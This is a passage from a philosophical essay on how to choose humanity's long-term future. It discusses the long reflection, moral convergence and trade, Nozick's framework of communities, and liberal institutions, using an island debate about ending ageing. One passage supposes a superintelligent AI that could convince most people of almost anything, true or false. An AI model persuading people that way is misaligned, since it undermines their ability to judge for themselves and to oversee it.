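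It also depends on who makes the final decision. If experts carry out whatever they conclude, the viatopia is equivalent to the ten-year commission, and Pettit's objection to an unaccountable master applies. If there is a second vote at the end, Ana has agreed only to a discussion and can still vote no. But if that vote is 150 years away, different people will cast it, and they can consent only for themselves. So approval of a waystation can make it legitimate, but doesn't give the destination majority support.

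People may also approve of leaving the outcome open because each group expects to win the debate. Suppose three groups have different visions of the future, and each values its own vision at 1, the other two at 0 and the present at 0.5. If each thinks reflection has a 60% chance of favouring its own vision, each expects 0.6 and votes yes. But those chances add up to 180%, so the groups can't all be right. If the true chance is one in three for each, every group has voted for something worth about 0.33 to it and would have done better to keep the present.

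The three groups would have a sounder reason to agree if they came to the same view through reflection, or if each could get most of what it wanted whoever won.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider both possibilities. They first ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. They think this is unlikely.

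People now widely agree that health and wealth are valuable, but this agreement may not last if circumstances change. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two walkers who start from the same spot and go ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the American government pressed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

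MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct moral view may well seem alien to most people, and those who learned it might not care. If learning it would automatically change what they wanted, they might prefer not to learn it, as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If realism is false, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same detailed answers. Even two people who both became utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. Because the range of near-best futures may be so narrow, a disagreement of that size could leave each of them without most of what they value.

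Superintelligent advisers would settle many disputes about facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the advisers would settle the other disputes, because most people would probably find the wishes of their far more reflective selves unappealing. They compare persuading such people to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

These arguments give good reason to doubt that people would reach complete agreement, but they don't rule out large areas of partial agreement, which is all that MacAskill and Moorhouse's hopes require. However, if centuries of debate would leave people better informed and still divided, the long reflection has no natural end, and its supporters need to explain who may end it and how.

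### Trade between moral views, and threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a small group wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies, and each would get a future close to the best by its own standards.

Groups can also share resources. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If they divide everything equally and live apart, each gets half of what it could have had. If they instead build a single society of wise and blissful people that achieves 90% of what each wants, both do much better. This fails when two groups want incompatible things from the same resources. Groups that each want everyone in the universe to worship their own god can't combine their projects, and if each group values every extra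 galaxy as much as the last, neither has much to offer the other.

Somebody with the correct view must also have something to trade. Great wealth might make people more generous, since they can enjoy only so much of it themselves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion they could earn annually on their wealth without touching the capital.

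Threats could undo the benefits. In one of the essay's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is worse by his standards than if she had never existed. If people used even 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit of harm counted 100 times as much as a unit of good, the total would be $99 - 100 = -1$, and the future would be worse than extinction. If harm counted ten times as much, the total would still be positive, at 89. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats closely, and say people are reluctant to publish on the subject because publicity could make threats more likely.

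Several other things could block both convergence and trade. If a few people hold all the power, probably none of them has the correct view. A majority can ban things that only a minority values, as Masley's Catholic town could ban the mosque. An early generation might lock in its own values before anyone has reflected or traded. Or competition between groups might decide the future, without anyone choosing it. Overall, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%.

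### Nozick's framework of communities

People could make a smaller version of the galactic bargain on Earth, with communities in place of galaxies. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Yogi Berra and several dozen other people, and asks what single society would be best for all of them. He does not believe there is one. He proposes a framework in which anyone may found any kind of community and try to persuade others to join, but not force them. A minimal state would protect people from violence and enforce their right to leave.

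Nozick thinks the framework would be useful even if one way of life were best for everyone. He asks readers to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and doubts that we are much better placed to plan one. He thinks it is easier to let people try many communities and abandon the bad ones than to design a good one in advance.

The communities needn't be free in the way the framework is. A commune may require everyone who stays to share everything equally, and a religious town may ban books. So people with opposed visions can support the framework, provided they are willing to persuade others rather than force them.

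Leaving the outcome open could increase the number of islanders who consent. Of the 65 opponents, perhaps 45 object only to a plan that would change their own lives, and the other 20 think nobody should escape ageing. If the island let one district end ageing and another keep it, the 45 could accept the result along with the 35 supporters, but the 20 could not. Bader argues in *The framework for utopia* that no arrangement can satisfy everyone's wishes about how other people live, because those wishes conflict, but that the framework can in principle satisfy everyone's wishes about their own community. That is a good reason to give priority to people's wishes about their own community. But as Bader also says, the framework is still imposed on people who want a different one.

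### Leaving, growing up and sharing water

The framework depends on people being able to leave, and Nozick admits that leaving is harder than it sounds. "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weak answer to someone who has spent her life in a place that is now changing. He suggests that people could refuse to join a community without a contract promising them compensation if it changes. That would help newcomers, but Ana was born on the island and never had the chance to negotiate one.

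Bader points out that when moving is expensive, people stay in communities they would rather leave, so staying doesn't show that they approve. A state that did more than Nozick allows, for instance by reducing the cost of moving, might bring more people into communities they like. Nozick's test has the same difficulty as later approval. Bader notices that a community could pass it by brainwashing its members, because it depends only on whether people now want to be elsewhere.

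Children don't choose their community. Nozick thinks somebody must make sure they know what else the world has to offer, but he sees that a strict community may not want its young people to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away. He leaves the problem unsolved. Natural Rights Libertarian's blog post *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* proposes letting adults who received too little education as children sue their parents or community leaders for damages. The author prefers this to school laws, which would give the state power over what children learn. But the people with the strongest claims might know too little to realise they could sue, and damages paid at 18 wouldn't replace the education they missed as children.

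Communities also compete for members and resources. In *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, Wolff takes up the philosopher Peter Singer's question of whether a community that shared its wealth could survive if its richer members were free to leave. Suppose that in a community of 100 people, 10 earn 100 units each and 90 earn 10. If they share equally, everyone gets 19. A rich member who leaves gets 100, and once all ten have left, the rest are back to 10 each. Meanwhile, poor outsiders would apply to join. Wolff expects this to reduce the variety Nozick hoped for, until most people live under something like capitalism before the welfare state. Their free choices might produce this outcome even though few of them wanted it.

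Some resources can't easily be divided between communities. The ageless district and Ana's district, for example, draw on the same lake. If 1,000 people in the ageless district have enough children to grow by 1% a year, there will be about 2,700 of them after a century, while the population of Ana's district stays level. Wolff explains that under Nozick's theory of property, someone who bought a country's whole water supply would owe compensation to anyone left worse off than if nobody owned the water. But Bader argues that the case for Nozick's framework doesn't supply a theory of property. Communities that agreed to live separately would therefore still have to agree on who gets the water.

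### Markets and democracy without a destination

A less radical proposal is to keep the institutions that rich democracies already have. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that markets governed by democracies are the best way to manage even a far future of advanced AI and space settlements. They think writers on the long-term future have spent too much effort asking which outcomes are best and too little asking which institutions would help people find them.

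Goldstein and Salib's main comparison is with Karl Marx, who saw wages falling and wealth accumulating in a few hands and predicted a crisis that would require a new kind of society. They say he was right that these pressures existed but didn't foresee how liberal societies would respond, with welfare states and many other changes. Nobody in the 19th century could have planned for jobs like coal mining to give way to jobs like ultrasound technician.

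Goldstein and Salib ask whether each of the standard arguments for these institutions would still hold. Prices bring out knowledge that people have but can't easily put into words, and they doubt that an AI planner could get it any other way. Markets also move resources to those who value them most and reward invention. Democratic leaders need the support of a large part of the population, and winning it costs less with things everyone can use, such as roads and research, than with private gifts. Giving the poor the vote makes the rich's promises to share wealth believable, which lowers the risk of revolution. Elections and rights help people with different values reach compromises. Goldstein and Salib concede that one argument may weaken, because pooling many people's judgements will add less if technology makes individual predictions very accurate.

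The argument that bears most directly on strange futures is that voters can correct errors without knowing which policy is best. They only need to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, because people will know less in advance about which policies work, and because a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for centuries.

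On the island, liberal institutions might produce a result without anyone voting on it. A company could sell the treatment openly, and people could buy it or not. If the first customers did well, others might follow, until most people had stopped ageing and were having few children. This is much more defensible than medicating the water supply, since each customer chose for herself. But if Ana never buys it, she will still grow old in a society that 65 of 100 citizens once told pollsters they didn't want. Liberal institutions give her little beyond the chance to campaign for a ban along the way.

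### A sure 45% against a chance of 50%

Goldstein and Salib call MacAskill a "faint-hearted" liberal, meaning that his proposals sound liberal but might not be in practice. MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib imagine two plans. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This plan has a 20% chance of reaching 50%. The other plan keeps markets and democracy and is certain to reach 45%.

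If failure is worth nothing, the first plan's expected value is $0.2 \times 50\% = 10\%$, far below the liberal plan's 45%. But only the first plan has any chance of reaching viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which plan follows from MacAskill's view, or whether the answer would change if the liberal plan reached only 15%. They would choose whichever institutions produce the most value on average.

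MacAskill can reply that the 50% mark defines what counts as a viatopia, and that he can use it without trying to maximise the chance of passing it. Someone who wants the best expected result will choose the sure 45% and then look for ways to gain the last 5 points. The coup would also destroy much of what he lists as part of viatopia, including open debate and preserved options. *Convergence and Compromise* treats concentrated power as an obstacle to great futures. Goldstein and Salib concede that liberalism may simply be one kind of viatopia, and credit MacAskill with many liberal proposals, such as guarding against coups that use AI.

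The example is more awkward for their own standard. The table shows the probability of success at which the coup's expected value would equal the liberal plan's, again counting failure as worth nothing. The last row is an added case.

| Value the liberal plan is certain to reach | Expected value of the coup at 20% | Chance of success at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | 90% |
| 15% | 10% | 30% |
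| 5% | 10% | 10% |

If liberal societies were heading for only 5% of the possible value, the bottom of MacAskill's estimate for the future as a whole, a rule of choosing the institutions with the highest expected value would favour the coup. Goldstein and Salib could answer that people planning coups overrate both their morals and their chances, and history supports them. But the case against seizing power would then depend on estimates nobody can check. Pettit's objection doesn't, because a group that rules without anyone controlling it is a master even if it is certain to succeed.

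### Two hundred years without growth

Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection for a different reason. Liberal societies grow, and growth changes them radically. An economy growing 3% a year becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years (they say roughly 360). People can't spend 200 years preparing for a change that large while it is already happening, so the reflection would first have to stop even modest growth. They ask whether that would require banning AI development and space settlement.

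MacAskill can reply that he wants to postpone only irreversible steps, such as "locking in values or spreading across the stars". People on Earth could keep getting richer while they waited, though perhaps more slowly. Even at 1% growth a year, the economy would be about seven times as large after 200 years. If the future may last for millions of years, a delay of two centuries takes up very little of it, although the people alive during those centuries would bear the loss.

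This reply answers the point about growth better than the point about enforcement. Somebody would have to stop every government and company from launching settlers or building forbidden AI, for longer than most constitutions have lasted. An authority strong enough to do that could easily become what the reflection was meant to prevent.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that liberal societies may already be holding a long reflection, having argued about values and revised their conclusions for centuries. They ask what new process anyone is proposing if that is so. MacAskill could point out that hardly any of that argument has been about the questions he thinks matter most, such as how many people there should be or what humanity owes to digital minds. He could ask for more assemblies and research on those questions without asking anyone to stop the economy.

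### An AI that reaches conclusions people reject

Goldstein and Salib imagine a superintelligent AI that completes the equivalent of millions of years of human reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions very different from what people believe. Society could force everyone to follow those conclusions, which would be illiberal. Or the AI could argue its case with no more power than anyone else, but it might persuade hardly anybody.

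Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition raises much the same choice. The earlier objections to ruling people by their predicted wishes apply to the first option. The second option is more promising than Goldstein and Salib suggest, because the AI could break its case into steps that people can check, and volunteers could try out its recommendations. If it still convinced nobody, people would miss some possible benefits, but no one would have wronged them.

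The opposite danger seems at least as serious. A machine that had thought for the equivalent of millions of years would not really argue "like anyone else", because it might be able to convince most people of almost anything, true or false. A vote held afterwards would show only that it had convinced them. Letting it argue is a safeguard only if people can hear competent opposition, perhaps from other AI systems, and have time to change their minds.

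### Permanent mistakes under liberal rule

The usual argument against simply carrying on is that it could lead to lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions can no longer change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the best-known case for taking lock-in seriously in a 2022 paper, which argues that advanced AI could preserve an institution's values indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that this requires one institution with unchallenged economic and military dominance, which has never existed, and that elections, divided powers and individual rights exist to prevent such dominance. They also see no obvious reason for groups in a liberal society to make permanent bargains when they can make temporary ones.

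Ana's side has 65 votes today. If it expects to lose its majority as people get used to the idea of longer lives, it has a reason to make a ban permanent now. The same is true of any group that is winning but expects to decline.

Liberal institutions could also unintentionally keep mediocre values in place. Voters remove governments when they notice something wrong, but many possible flaws in a common-sense utopia would not bother its voters. Animals can't vote or protest, people who never come to exist can't complain, and designers could build digital workers who never object to their treatment. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that past victims of discrimination won much of their progress by speaking up for themselves, which none of these groups could do.

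Goldstein and Salib offer two answers. The first is that open debate tends to improve values over time, because people who refuse to hear unwelcome arguments lose allies and influence. They say this depends on true ideas spreading better than merely catchy ones, which Hanson's account of cultural drift gives reason to doubt. The second is that liberalism doesn't need moral progress, since markets satisfy people's preferences even when everyone is selfish. They concede that this works only if welfare consists in satisfying preferences. If it consists in pleasure or in things like friendship and art, a society could efficiently give its members what they want for millions of years and still miss most of the welfare it could have achieved.

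Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to change, perhaps radically. People could produce AI voters cheaply and design them to vote as their makers wish, so whoever bought the most computing power could win every election. Possible remedies include capping AIs' share of the vote, limiting how fast AIs multiply, and requiring builders to give AIs basic liberal values. Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would have to go into a constitution, where ordinary majorities could not change them.

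So even this plan would make some things very hard to change. MacAskill wants viatopia to be hard to overturn, and Nozick thinks the framework should be permanently voluntary. A rule that takes two-thirds of the votes to change protects the island from a bare majority that wants to silence its opponents. It would also stop 60 citizens out of 100 from correcting the rule after living under it had shown them it was a mistake.
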